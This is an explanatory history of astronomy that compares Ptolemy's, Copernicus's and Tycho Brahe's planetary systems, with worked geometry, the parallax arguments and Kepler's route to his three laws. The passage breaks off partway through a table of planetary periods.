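# How heliocentrism beat Tycho Brahe's geoheliocentric system

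## What the rival planetary systems had to explain

Heliocentrism is the view that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Nicolaus Copernicus worked it out mathematically in *De Revolutionibus (On the Revolutions)* in 1543. The established astronomy was Earth-centred and had taken its lasting form from Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria some fourteen centuries earlier. From the early seventeenth century, the serious rival to the Copernican system was one that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had published in 1588, although popular accounts usually describe a contest between Copernicus and Ptolemy. In Tycho's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. His system and the Copernican one give the same positions for the Sun, the Moon and the planets, so astronomers could not tell from those positions alone which was right. Direct evidence that the Earth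 travels around the Sun came only in 1729, when most astronomers had already accepted that it does.

### The appearances

Over a night, the stars, the Moon and the planets rise in the east and set in the west, as the Sun does by day. The stars keep their patterns as they move, so astronomers chart everything else against them.

Against the background of the stars, the Sun moves eastward about one degree a day and returns to the same star after a year. Its path, the ecliptic, runs through the constellations of the zodiac. The Moon goes round the same way in a month. Both vary a little in speed, but neither reverses direction.

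The five planets visible to the naked eye (Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn) drift eastward most of the time, close to the ecliptic. At intervals each one slows, stops, moves westward for some weeks or months, then stops again and resumes its eastward course. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion. Mars, the usual example, reverses for a couple of months every two years or so, according to NASA's *Want to watch Mars in retrograde from your backyard?*. EarthSky's *Why no retrograde motion for Mars in 2026?* gives 10 January 2027 as the approximate start of the next reversal, and *2027 Mars Events*, a calendar on the small astronomy site Derekscope, gives 1 April as the end, about 81 days later.

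Mars also changes greatly in brightness. Copernicus observed that it seems to equal Jupiter when it shines all night, but at other times a careful observer finds it barely as bright as a second-magnitude star.

Any system had to reproduce two regularities that connect the planets with the Sun. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backward in the sky only around opposition, when they stand opposite the Sun and rise at sunset. Mercury and Venus never reach opposition, because Venus stays within 50 degrees of the Sun and Mercury stays even closer.

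### Ptolemy's deferent and epicycle

Ptolemy explained each planet's motion with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth, the deferent. EarthSky compares this to someone whirling a ball on a string while turning on the spot.

On the outer part of the epicycle, both motions carry Mars eastward, so it moves fast. On the inner part, nearest the Earth, the epicycle carries Mars westward while the deferent still carries it eastward. If the westward motion is faster, Mars appears from the Earth to move backward. Mars is also nearest at that moment, which explains its brightness.

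Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle with a radius of 39½ parts, on a deferent with a radius of 60. The epicycle's centre moves forward 0.524 degrees a day, completing a circuit in 687 days, and the arm from that centre to Mars turns 0.986 degrees a day, or once a year. Multiplying each angle by its radius gives a forward motion of 60 × 0.524 = 31.4 and, at the point nearest the Earth, a backward motion of 39.5 × 0.986 = 38.9. Mars therefore has a net backward motion of 7.5 units a day at a distance of 20.5 parts, which gives a westward drift of 7.5 ÷ 20.5, or about 0.37 degrees a day.

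Planets also speed up and slow down in ways that this simple pair of circles does not reproduce. Ptolemy therefore placed the centre of the deferent away from the Earth and made the epicycle's centre move at a constant angular speed as seen from a third point, the equant. These refinements do not change the basic mechanism of the backward loop.

The weakness of Ptolemy's system is that the Sun's yearly period appears in the model of every planet, and nothing in the system explains why. To make Mars turn back only in opposition, Ptolemy had to keep the arm of its epicycle parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun (strictly, to the Sun's average position). He had to do the same for Jupiter and Saturn. For Mercury and Venus, he instead kept the epicycle's centre lined up with the Sun.

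### How Copernicus let the Earth overtake Mars

Copernicus dropped the large epicycles and let the Earth go round the Sun once a year, between Venus and Mars. The planets nearer the Sun move faster. NASA compares the Earth and Mars to racing cars on an oval track, with the Earth in the inside lane making two laps in roughly the time Mars takes for one. The Earth gains about 0.46 degrees a day on Mars and passes it every 780 days, or about 26 months. As the Earth passes, Mars seems to move backward against the stars, much as a slower car does when seen from the car overtaking it.

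The Earth moves at about 29.8 kilometres a second and Mars at about 24.1. At opposition they move in the same direction, so Mars falls behind by 5.7 kilometres a second, or roughly 490,000 kilometres a day. Across an average gap of 78 million kilometres, this makes Mars appear to move backward by 0.36 degrees a day. Ptolemy's circles gave 0.37. The small difference comes from the exact proportions of the circles, not from the choice of the Earth or the Sun as the moving body.

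Astronomers state such distances in astronomical units. One astronomical unit (AU) is the mean distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, and the mean distance of Mars from the Sun is 1.52 AU. Copernicus had no good value for the Earth's distance from the Sun, but he knew the ratio between the two distances. In an outline of his theory that he circulated in manuscript by 1514, he gave the Earth's circle a radius of 25 and that of Mars a radius of 38, a ratio of 1.52. Ptolemy's model already contained the same ratio, 60 ÷ 39½, but as a proportion between two circles belonging to Mars, with no bearing on how far Mars was from any other planet. Once the Earth's orbit replaces the epicycles, such proportions put all the planets on one scale.

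Copernicus put most weight on his system's explanation of why the outer planets appear to move backward at opposition. In his system, opposition occurs when the Earth passes between the planet and the Sun, so the timing of the backward motion is not a coincidence. The backward arc must be wider for Mars than for Jupiter, and wider for Jupiter than for Saturn, because a more distant planet shifts less when the observer moves. Mars must also be brightest when it moves backward. Copernicus said that this harmony of motion and size could be found in no other way. That claim was too strong, because Tycho's later system had the same harmony with the Earth at rest, but it was a good argument against Ptolemy.

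Copernicus's theory had no overall advantage over Ptolemy's in predicting planetary positions. Copernicus still built every motion out of steady circles, and he used small epicycles in place of Ptolemy's equant. In his observing notebooks, Tycho compared his own sightings with tables computed from each theory, and an essay in the science review Inference collects these comparisons. In August 1593 the Ptolemaic tables put Mars about five degrees ahead of its observed place, and the Copernican tables put it more than four degrees behind, errors of eight to ten times the width of the full Moon. The Copernican tables were usually closer for Jupiter, and the Ptolemaic tables for the Sun. These differences were not evidence for or against the Earth's motion, because the errors for Mars came largely from the steady circles that both theories used. Johannes Kepler later removed those errors with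 an elliptical orbit.

### When two theories fit the same observations

In Tycho's compromise of 1588, the Earth stays at rest in the middle, the Moon and the Sun orbit it, and the five planets orbit the Sun. Seen from the Earth, the Sun, the Moon and the planets all lie in the same directions as in the Copernican system.

Kinematics describes the circles, periods and speeds of motions without their causes, while dynamics explains motions by forces and laws. The rudimentary dynamics of the sixteenth century favoured a resting Earth. Aristotle had taught that heavy things move towards the centre of the universe and come to rest there. According to Copernicus's summary, Ptolemy had added that a spinning Earth would have burst apart long ago, that falling bodies would miss the spot below them, and that clouds would always drift westward. Copernicus answered that natural rotation does not tear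 a body apart, and that the nearby air shares the Earth's motion. He compared people on the Earth to sailors on a calm sea, who see the land slide away and think they are standing still. His reply was reasonable, but he had no laws of motion from which to derive it.

Two theories are observationally equivalent when they predict the same results for a stated class of observations. Astronomers knew an example long before Tycho. The Sun appears to move faster in one half of the year than in the other, and a theorist can reproduce this in two ways. One is to put the Sun on a circle of radius *R* whose centre lies a distance *e* from the Earth. The other is to centre the circle on the Earth and have it carry a small epicycle of radius *e*, with the Sun always in the same direction from the epicycle's centre. In both constructions, the line from the Earth to the Sun is the sum of the same two arrows,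 one of length *R* that turns and one of length *e* that stays fixed in direction. The order in which the arrows are added doesn't matter, so both constructions put the Sun in the same place at every moment, and no observation of its position can distinguish them.

Andreas Osiander, the theologian who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, used this example in an unsigned foreword that he added without Copernicus's permission. He wrote that when several hypotheses fit one motion, the astronomer will choose the one that is easiest to grasp. Such hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable", as long as the calculations agree with observations. Philosophers now call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not decide between rival theories. Osiander thought that only divine revelation could resolve it. Copernicus clearly disagreed, since he told the Pope in his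 preface that he had written the book to prove the Earth's motion.

Tycho's system and the Copernican one agree on the directions of the Sun, the Moon and the planets, but they can differ about the stars. If the Earth travels around the Sun, an observer sees a star from places 2 AU apart over the course of a year, so the star's direction should shift slightly. A stationary Earth would produce no such shift. Half of the yearly shift is called the star's annual parallax, and it shrinks with distance: a star with an annual parallax of *p* arcseconds is about 206,265 ÷ *p* AU away.

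An arcminute is one sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is one sixtieth of an arcminute. The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide. A US quarter, 24.26 millimetres across, covers one arcminute at a distance of 83 metres and one arcsecond at five kilometres. Tycho's best naked-eye measurements were accurate to about an arcminute, but no star other than the Sun has an annual parallax as large as one arcsecond.

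Nobody in the sixteenth century observed any parallax in the stars. Copernicus took this as proof that the stars are so far away that the Earth's orbit is negligible in comparison, but a reader who doubted him could take it as a sign that the Earth does not move. Both inferences were consistent with all the observations made up to that time.

### Three separate questions

People often speak of "the motion of the Earth" as one thing that Copernicus asserted and his opponents denied. The dispute involved three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others:

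- Do the other planets circle the Sun?
- Does the Earth travel round the Sun?
- Does the Earth spin on its axis?

Copernicus treated the Earth's daily spin separately from its position. He argued for the spin first, citing the ancient Greeks Heraclides and Ecphantus, who had let the Earth turn while leaving it in the middle of the universe. On the planets he began with the late Roman writer Martianus Capella, who had Venus and Mercury circling the Sun. Copernicus wrote that it would not be a mistake to centre Mars, Jupiter and Saturn on the Sun too, on circles wide enough to enclose the Earth. He had not yet set the Earth moving around the Sun at that step of the argument, so the arrangement he had described was very close to the system Tycho published 45 years later.

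The main systems differ as follows.

| System | Other planets circle the Sun | Earth travels round the Sun | Earth spins daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemaic | No | No | No |
| Geoheliocentric (Tychonic) | Yes | No | No |
| Semi-Tychonic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heliocentric (Copernican) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observation that puts Venus in orbit round the Sun rules out the first row and leaves the other three standing. A demonstration that the Earth spins does nothing to show that it goes anywhere. The answers came from different people using different instruments, over more than two centuries:

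- **1543:** Copernicus publishes the heliocentric system.
- **1588:** Tycho publishes the geoheliocentric system.
- **1609:** Kepler publishes his elliptical orbit for Mars.
- **1610:** Galileo Galilei sees through his telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's.
- **1651:** The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli publishes a long weighing of the arguments for and against a moving Earth.
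- **1687:** Isaac Newton publishes his laws of motion and gravitation.
- **1729:** James Bradley announces stellar aberration, a yearly shift in the stars' directions due to the Earth's velocity.
- **1838:** Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel publishes a convincing annual parallax for a star.
- **1851:** Léon Foucault demonstrates the Earth's rotation with a pendulum.
- **1915:** Albert Einstein completes the general theory of relativity.

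## Why Tycho's and Copernicus's systems give the same planetary positions (1588)

To work out where Mars appears from the Earth, an astronomer needs two arrows, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Placed end to end, they lead from the Earth to Mars:

Mars from the Earth = the Sun from the Earth + Mars from the Sun

The position of Mars as seen from the Earth is the sum of two arrows, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. These arrows have the same lengths and turn at the same rates in both systems. Copernicus held the Sun still, so the Earth moves around it. Tycho held the Earth still, so the Sun moves around the Earth and carries Mars's orbit along. The sum of the arrows is the same at every moment in both systems, so Mars appears in the same place. The same argument works for the other planets. The Moon circles the Earth in both systems, so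 its position is the same too.

### A worked example

Assume circular orbits and put the Sun at the origin, with distances in AU. Let the Earth be at (1, 0), and let Mars be 1.524 AU from the Sun at an angle of 60 degrees. The coordinates of Mars are then 1.524 × cos 60° = 0.762 and 1.524 × sin 60° = 1.320. Subtracting the Earth's coordinates from those of every body puts the Earth at the origin, which gives Tycho's arrangement.

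| Body | Copernicus (Sun at rest) | Tycho (Earth at rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Earth | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mars | (0.762, 1.320) | (−0.238, 1.320) |

In both columns, Mars is 0.238 AU to the left of the Earth and 1.320 AU above it. The distance is √(0.238² + 1.320²), or 1.34 AU, and the direction is about 100 degrees.

After another 130 days the Earth has caught up with Mars, and both are at about 128 degrees as seen from the Sun. Mars is at opposition, 0.524 AU from the Earth. In Tycho's system, the Sun is 1 AU from the Earth on one side and Mars is 0.524 AU from it on the other. In both systems, Mars appears from the Earth to move backward by 0.36 degrees a day.

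In *The Copernican Revolution*, Thomas Kuhn proves the two systems equivalent without using coordinates. He imagines a clockwork model in which one rigid arm joins the Earth to the Sun and another joins the Sun to Mars. If someone picks up the running model and puts it down with the Sun fixed where the Earth used to be, the arms keep their lengths and speeds, so the three bodies keep their relative positions.

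The two systems give the same planetary positions whatever the shape of the orbits. An astronomer who adds an epicycle to the path of Mars, or replaces the path with an ellipse, changes the arrow from the Sun to Mars, and both systems use that arrow. *Tycho Brahe and Observational Astronomy*, a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, points out more generally that any improvement to one system could be incorporated directly into the other. The notes add that someone watching the planets from the Moon or from Mars would also see the same thing under both systems.

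### Why Ptolemy's distances were different

Ptolemy's model of Mars contains the same two arrows in the opposite order. The radius of the deferent corresponds to the arrow that Copernicus drew from the Sun to Mars, and the radius of the epicycle corresponds to the arrow from the Earth to the Sun. But Ptolemy's theory fixed only the ratio of the two lengths, so doubling both circles would put Mars twice as far away in the same direction.

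Setting the epicycle's radius of 39½ parts equal to 1 AU would put Mars exactly where Copernicus and Tycho had it. The Ptolemaic system instead always kept Mars farther from the Earth than the Sun was, so Mars's closest approach, 20½ parts, had to be at least 1 AU. This makes the radius of the deferent at least 2.9 AU. Astronomers could not tell which scale was right from directions seen from the Earth.

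Unlike Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho could not freely choose the size of Mars's orbit. It had to be 1.52 times the size of the Earth's orbit around the Sun in Copernicus's system, or of the Sun's orbit around the Earth in Tycho's. In both systems, Mars is therefore closer to the Earth than the Sun is when Mars is at opposition. A good measurement of Mars's distance could count against Ptolemy, but it could not decide between Copernicus and Tycho.

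### Two versions of the Tychonic system

Whether the equivalence extends to the stars depends on which version of the Tychonic system one has in mind.

In Tycho's own version, the sphere of stars is centred on the Earth and turns once a day. It has no yearly motion, so the stars show no annual parallax. *Tycho Brahe's model*, a page on a Polish website about Copernicus, points out that Tycho could also put the stars just beyond Saturn.

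The other version is a full change of coordinates. It subtracts the Earth's position from everything, as in the table above, including the stars. Every star then shares the Sun's yearly motion and traces a circle 1 AU in radius. In the Copernican system, the Earth moves 2 AU sideways in half a year, so a star 3,438 AU away, at right angles to the line between the Earth and the Sun, appears to shift by two arcminutes (an annual parallax of one arcminute). In the full change of coordinates, the Earth stays still and the star moves 2 AU sideways, which produces the same shift. In Tycho's own version, there is no shift because neither the Earth nor the star makes this yearly motion.

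So stellar parallax could count against the system that Tycho published, but not against the Copernican system rewritten with the Earth at rest. Kuhn avoids this difference in his proof by first enlarging the sphere of the stars until any parallax is too small to detect. People who call Tycho's and Copernicus's systems "mathematically identical" usually make the same assumption without saying so.

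### Tycho's reasons for keeping the Earth still

Tycho was looking for a system like this long before he had one. In a 1574 lecture at Copenhagen, he praised Copernicus for getting rid of the equant and promised to show how the Copernican numbers could work with the Earth at rest. *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (Blair, 1990) traces Tycho's reasons through his letters. He disliked Ptolemy's system because it didn't explain why the planets' motions were tied to the Sun, and he objected to Copernicus's system mainly because it had the Earth moving.

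Part of that objection was physical. Tycho called the Earth a "lazy and ignoble" body, too heavy and dense for rapid motion, while the fine substance of the heavens was naturally suited to it. He also argued that on a turning Earth a cannonball would fly farther in one direction than in the other. He hesitated over the daily rotation only once, in a letter of 1584. There he granted that a turning Earth would be a shorter explanation of the sky's daily motion, but immediately decided that such a heavy body could not spin so fast.

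Tycho also took Scripture seriously as evidence. Christoph Rothmann, a Copernican and court astronomer at Kassel, told him that the Bible's writers had adapted their language to ordinary readers. Tycho replied that the prophets might speak simply but would not say something false. According to Blair, Tycho rarely relied on Scripture alone, and after this exchange he mostly returned to astronomy.

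Tycho's main astronomical argument against a moving Earth was that he had looked for stellar parallax and found none. If the Earth moved, a star's total yearly shift had to be smaller than the arcminute or so he could measure. Kuhn puts the resulting gap between Saturn and the stars at 700 times Saturn's distance from the Sun. Tycho thought so much empty space was absurd, and that the size the stars would need to be at such a distance was even more absurd. The missing parallax was a real observation, and his system explained it without any further assumption. His view of how much empty space God would allow is much weaker evidence.

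Tycho also collected errors in Copernicus's numbers. He sent an assistant to Frauenburg, where Copernicus had worked, and found that Copernicus's latitude for the town was wrong by about three arcminutes. These corrections helped astronomers, but they gave no reason to prefer a stationary Earth, because a corrected Copernican system would fit the new observations just as well.

### The parallax of Mars

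Tycho tried to measure the distance of Mars by its daily parallax. Daily parallax, unlike the annual parallax of the stars, arises because an observer stands on the Earth's surface and not at its centre. This slightly changes the direction in which a nearby body appears, most of all near the horizon. The effect is larger for closer bodies.

Tycho accepted the ancient value of about three arcminutes for the Sun's parallax. Mars's parallax should then be less than three arcminutes if Ptolemy was right, and nearly six at an average opposition if Copernicus was right. In 1584 Tycho wrote that his observations of 1582 and 1583 had given Mars a parallax much too small for Copernicus's system, and he concluded that the Earth did not travel around the Sun. In 1588 he wrote that the same observations had shown a parallax larger than the Sun's.

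Tycho cannot have measured either result. The Sun's parallax is about nine arcseconds, and that of Mars is always less than half an arcminute, far too small for his instruments. *The Brahe System*, published by the Worth Library, a Dublin library of early printed books, lists several explanations for the reversal, including that he misremembered and that he corrected later observations, made in 1587, with a faulty table for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Kepler had blamed Tycho's assistants, but Blair notes that the calculations are in Tycho's own hand. She points out that by 1588 Tycho had a system of his own in which Mars had to come closer to Earth than the Sun, so the first result now counted against it. Whichever explanation is right, the observations gave no real support to his system over Ptolemy's.

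After the reversal, Tycho also lost his best argument against Copernicus, and he replaced it with one about comets. He thought that if the Earth moved, comets near opposition should appear to move backward, and two comets had passed near opposition without doing so. But Tycho also held that comets circle the Sun. If they do, their apparent motion is the sum of the same two arrows as a planet's, and treating the Earth as stationary cannot remove a backward loop. Blair makes the same objection. Tycho nonetheless told the Bolognese mathematician Giovanni Antonio Magini in 1590 that comets refuted Copernicus mathematically.

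### Crossing orbits and the end of the solid spheres

Mars's close approach to Earth raised another problem, because it means that the circle of Mars crosses the circle of the Sun in Tycho's diagram. The two bodies never collide, since Mars always stays 1.52 AU from the Sun. But many astronomers believed that solid, transparent spheres carried the planets, and the sphere of Mars would have had to cut through the sphere of the Sun.

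Tycho said that giving up the solid spheres was the hardest step. The comet of 1577 helped him take it. He found no daily parallax in the comet, so he placed it well beyond the Moon, where its path would have run through the planetary spheres. He also searched the Bible and decided that it did not require solid heavens. The University of Oklahoma Libraries compare the planets in Tycho's fluid heavens to fish swimming in the sea. Tycho seems to have completed the system in 1583 or 1584. He published it in 1588 in a chapter he hastily added to his book on the comet.

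### Reinhold, Wittich and the quarrel with Ursus

Other astronomers had already worked out part or all of Tycho's system. *The Tychonic System* (Vanin 2026) gives the fullest list. In about 1500, the Indian astronomer Nilakantha Somayaji had all five planets circling the Sun. In Germany, Erasmus Reinhold computed the Prutenic tables of 1551 from Copernicus's book, according to *Inference*. Some time before his death in 1553, he also reworked the Copernican system so that the Sun moved instead of the Earth, keeping all of Copernicus's distances. He seems to have treated this as pure mathematics, and he left it in manuscript.

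Paul Wittich, a mathematician from Silesia, may have influenced Tycho directly. In 1578 he drew a diagram in his copy of *De Revolutionibus* with Mercury and Venus circling the Sun and the other planets circling the Earth. He discussed his diagrams with Tycho while staying with him for part of the summer of 1580. Historians once mistook some of Wittich's notes for Tycho's own.

Nicolaus Reimers, known as Ursus, published a similar system in the same year as Tycho, who accused him of plagiarism. Ursus replied with a book on astronomical hypotheses, which Launert's *Astronomische Hypothesen des Nicolaus Reimers Ursus* presents as a polemic against Tycho. The Worth Library accepts the accusation, while Vanin says that historians have never conclusively proved it. Tycho also accused another German, Helisaeus Roeslin. According to Vanin, Roeslin wrote in a letter that he had not known of Tycho's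 system.

Unlike Tycho, Ursus had the Earth turn daily, which makes his system semi-Tychonic, and placed the orbit of Mars entirely outside the Sun's. The daily turning does not affect where the planets appear, but the larger orbit does. A circle centred on the Sun can enclose the Sun's own orbit only if its radius is more than 2 AU. At 2 AU, the motion of Mars around the Sun would carry it forward at opposition by 2 × 0.524 = 1.05 units a day, and the Sun's motion would carry it back by only 0.99, so Mars would never appear to reverse. If Ursus meant his diagram as plain circles drawn to scale, it avoids crossing orbits but loses the retrograde motion of Mars. Roeslin's version, in which the two orbits just touch, has the same problem.

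Tycho's pupil Christen Sørensen, known as Longomontanus, published the first full set of tables for a system of this kind in 1622. He too made the Earth turn daily. In Riccioli's version of 1651, Mercury, Venus and Mars circled the Sun, while Jupiter and Saturn circled the Earth. The distances of Jupiter and Saturn therefore no longer followed from their motions, as they had in Tycho's system. Barker (2024), in *The Persistence of Tychonism*, says that Riccioli went back to five planets around the Sun in 1665. Barker also says that the Earth turned daily in the 1651 version, but Vanin says that it stood still, which is more plausible because Riccioli argued against a spinning Earth.

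### Whether the system was a serious rival

Vanin thinks historians have taken Tycho's system too seriously. He considers it a step backwards, contrived to keep the Earth still after Copernicus had found the better answer. By Tycho's own figures, the Sun had 139 times the volume of the Earth, yet it circled the Earth. Tycho rejected Aristotle's unchanging heavens and solid spheres but kept Aristotle's distinction between light heavens and a heavy Earth. He never worked out the details of the planetary orbits. Vanin finds almost nobody outside the Jesuit order who adopted the system as Tycho left it, and he doubts that many of the Jesuits believed in it.

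Kuhn takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the system won over most of the skilled astronomers who could not accept a moving Earth, because it kept the mathematical advantages of Copernicus's system without the physical and religious difficulties. Barker follows the tradition into the eighteenth century. Some of his best evidence comes from the university at Turku, now in Finland, where Lutheran professors, who were not bound by papal decrees, taught versions of the system between 1640 and 1720.

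Some of this disagreement is about whom to count as a follower of Tycho. Simon Kexlerus, the first of the Turku professors on Barker's list, preferred an Earth that turns daily. Barker counts him as a follower, but Vanin regards a turning Earth as a different theory. On Vanin's definition there were certainly few strict followers. Barker's broader definition is more useful for asking whether the Earth travels around the Sun, because everyone on his list said it does not.

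Vanin is right that Tycho built the system to keep the Earth at rest, as is clear from the lecture of 1574. That is a reason for suspicion, but neither this motive nor a shortage of followers makes the system false. A better objection is physical. Kuhn, who is kinder to the system than Vanin, finds it hard to imagine any mechanism that would make the planets move this way. Even at the time, Roeslin could not understand how, without solid spheres, the planets kept up with the Sun on its yearly trip around the Earth. But the comet of 1577 was just as damaging to the spheres that Copernicus had used, and in 1588 the Copernicans could not say what moved their planets either.

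## Kepler's demand for physical causes (1596 to 1631)

Johannes Kepler thought that a planetary theory should explain what moves the planets as well as where they appear. He had learned the Copernican system at Tübingen from Michael Maestlin, one of its few early converts. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes* quote him as accepting it for "physical, or if you prefer, metaphysical reasons". In his first book, the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (*Cosmographic Mystery*) of 1596, he asked why there were exactly six planets and what determined their distances and motions. He answered the first question by fitting the five regular solids between the planets' spheres, which was wrong. He also looked for a rule connecting a planet's speed with its distance from the Sun, because he already suspected that the Sun drove the planets.

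Kepler needed better observations to test his ideas, so he went to work for Tycho in Prague. Tycho first made him write a reply to Ursus, who had claimed that astronomical hypotheses are only devices for calculation. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of Tufts University lecture notes, discusses this reply, in which Kepler granted that two hypotheses can agree in their geometry but argued that "each hypothesis will have its own peculiar corollary in the physical realm". This also answers Osiander, because when two systems give the same positions, an astronomer can still compare the causes each one needs. Tycho died in 1601 and Kepler left the reply unpublished, but he now had Tycho's observations of Mars to work on.

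### Mars in three forms

Kepler published *Astronomia nova (New Astronomy)* in 1609. He had finished it four years earlier, but a dispute with Tycho's heirs over the rights to Tycho's observations delayed publication. In the introduction he grants that the Ptolemaic, Copernican and Tychonic systems are "for practical purposes equivalent to a hair's breadth". He set out to correct the theory of Mars in all three systems, and then to show from physical causes that only the Copernican system was true.

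The steps in *Astronomia nova* follow the order of Kepler's argument, which may not be the order in which he made the discoveries. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, therefore cautions against taking the book as a diary of the research, although it reads like one and includes false starts.

Kepler's first change applied to all three systems. Earlier astronomers had measured the planets' motions from the "mean Sun", an empty point at the centre of the Earth's orbit (or, in Tycho's system, the Sun's orbit). Kepler measured them from the Sun itself, because he did not believe an empty point could move a planet. Tycho had objected that the mean Sun already gave good positions. Kepler replied that this was true near opposition, where the choice makes little difference, but elsewhere the choice could shift Mars's calculated position by more than a degree.

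The change also simplified the description of Mars's movements north and south of the ecliptic, for which Ptolemy and Copernicus had needed complicated models. Measured from the true Sun, the planet's orbit lies in a plane with a constant tilt of about 1 degree 50 arcminutes.

### The error of 8 arcminutes

Kepler then built a provisional model, which he called the vicarious hypothesis. Like Ptolemy's theory, it used a circle with an equant. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle halfway between the equant and the point from which he measured the motion, but Kepler let the centre lie anywhere on the line between the equant and the Sun.

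Kepler fitted the model to oppositions, because at opposition Mars lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. Four oppositions were enough to determine the model, but he knew no direct way to calculate it and needed about 70 rounds of trial and error. He then checked the model against eight more oppositions. The largest error was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds, about the same as the error in Tycho's observations.

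The model nonetheless gave the wrong distances. Kepler used the triangle formed by the Earth, the Sun and Mars to calculate the distance of Mars, since he knew the triangle's angles and the length of one side. These distances put the centre of the circle about halfway from the Sun to the equant, whereas the model had put it a little more than 0.6 of the way. When he moved the centre to the halfway point, the model's directions for Mars were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

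Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. The website Kepler's Discovery quotes Kepler's remark that Ptolemy had not claimed an accuracy better than 10 arcminutes. The model was good enough by that standard, but Tycho's observations were usually good to 2 arcminutes, so Kepler concluded that he had to abandon the circle, the equant or both. He wrote that his corrections to the model would already have been sufficient if he had thought he could ignore the 8 arcminutes.

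### The Earth's changing speed

Before going further with Mars, Kepler needed a better orbit for the Earth. Every planet known to Ptolemy had an equant, so it moved faster when nearer and slower when farther away. The exception was the Earth, or the Sun if the Earth is taken to be at rest. Tycho had the Sun moving at a constant speed on a circle whose centre was offset from the Earth by 0.036 of the radius, a fraction called the eccentricity. On his theory, the Sun only appears to change speed, because we see it from off centre.

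Kepler tested this by using Mars as a landmark. Mars returns to the same place relative to the Sun every 687 days, but the Earth is then 43 days short of completing its second circuit. Observations 687 days apart therefore show Mars in the same place from different points on the Earth's orbit. Each observation gives a triangle, and all the triangles share the side from the Sun to Mars. Kepler could solve them to compare the Earth's distances from the Sun and locate the centre of its orbit.

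His results for the eccentricity ranged from about 0.015 to 0.025, all well below Tycho's value. He settled on 0.018, exactly half of Tycho's. As a check, he compared the Sun's smallest and largest apparent widths. Their ratio was 30 to 31, which gives an eccentricity of 0.0164.

Halving the eccentricity still gives accurate directions for the Sun, as long as the speed really changes. At constant speed, a body on an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.036 comes as close as 0.964 times its average distance, where it appears to move 1 ÷ 0.964 = 1.037 times as fast as average. With half the eccentricity, its closest distance is 0.982 times the average. If its real speed there also rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.982, it appears to move 1 ÷ 0.982² = 1.037 times as fast as average. Tycho's solar theory could therefore give accurate directions even though its distances were wrong.

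This removed an obstacle to Kepler's physics, because the Earth now sped up and slowed down like the other planets. But it did not show that the Earth moves, because in Tycho's system the same triangles show that the Sun speeds up as it nears the Earth. Kepler also worked out the corresponding correction for Ptolemy's epicycle.

### The area law and the ellipse

Kepler replaced the equant with the physical rule that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. Finding how long a planet took over part of its orbit meant adding up its changing distances, which was very laborious, so he used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet as a shortcut. This became the area law, now known as Kepler's second law, that the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Mars is 1.38 AU from the Sun at its nearest and 1.67 AU at its farthest, so it moves about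 20 per cent faster at its nearest, and the shorter line sweeps out the same area in the same time. Elsewhere on the orbit, the distance rule and the area law agree exactly only if "speed" means the part of the motion at right angles to the line from the Sun.

When Kepler combined the area law with a circular orbit, his calculated position for Mars was about 8 arcminutes ahead of the true one in one part of the orbit and 8 behind in another. Triangulation also showed that the orbit was narrower than a circle. He then tried an egg-shaped path, which he approximated with an ellipse, and got errors of almost the same size in the opposite directions. The true path therefore had to lie halfway between the circle and the egg shape. That path is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a result now called Kepler's first law. An ellipse has two foci, and their distances from any point on the curve add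 up to the same total.

The ellipse is nearly a circle. Its short axis is 0.43 per cent shorter than its long axis, so in a drawing 20 centimetres wide the difference is less than a millimetre. Kepler tested the finished theory against 28 of Tycho's observations from 1582 to 1595. The average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest was under 6.

Newton later said that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse. That is unfair for Mars, since the area law and Tycho's observations together leave very little choice of shape. It is fairer for the other planets, for which Kepler assumed an ellipse and fitted its dimensions. Mercury was too hard to observe, and the rest had orbits too close to circles for Tycho's data to show the difference.

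### One cause in the Sun

Kepler proposed that the Sun rotates and sends out an influence that sweeps the planets around with it. Kepler's Discovery describes how he compared the Sun to a magnet, following William Gilbert, the English physician who had argued in 1600 that the Earth is a magnet. The influence weakens with distance, so a planet slows down as it moves away from the Sun. A second magnetic action, between the Sun and fibres inside the planet, alternately draws the planet in and pushes it out, turning its circular path into an ellipse.

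If the Earth moves, this one cause in the Sun drives all six planets by the same rule. If the Earth is at rest, the Sun still has to drive the other five, because their speeds depend on their distances from it. But something else must drive the Sun around the Earth, and the five planets must somehow follow it.

A follower of Tycho could answer that the Earth drives the Sun. Kepler believed that the Earth drove the Moon, and in the corrected solar theory the Sun moved faster when it was nearer the Earth. But the Earth would then have to move the much larger Sun, while the Sun moved five planets.

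Kepler also drew the path Mars would follow through space if the Earth stood still. It loops around the Earth like a pretzel and never closes. While astronomers believed in solid spheres, they could explain such a path as the combined turning of several spheres. Tycho had rejected the spheres, so his system needed another cause for the loops. Kepler's ellipse also needed a cause, but it was a much simpler path to explain.

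### The harmonic law

In March 1618, Kepler found the rule he had been seeking since 1596, and he published it the next year in *Harmonices Mundi (The Harmony of the World)*. According to this harmonic law, his third, the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the mean distance from the Sun for all the planets. With periods in years and distances in AU, the square of the period equals the cube of the distance.

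| Planet | Period (years) | Mean distance (AU) | Period squared | Distance cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.615 | 0.723 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
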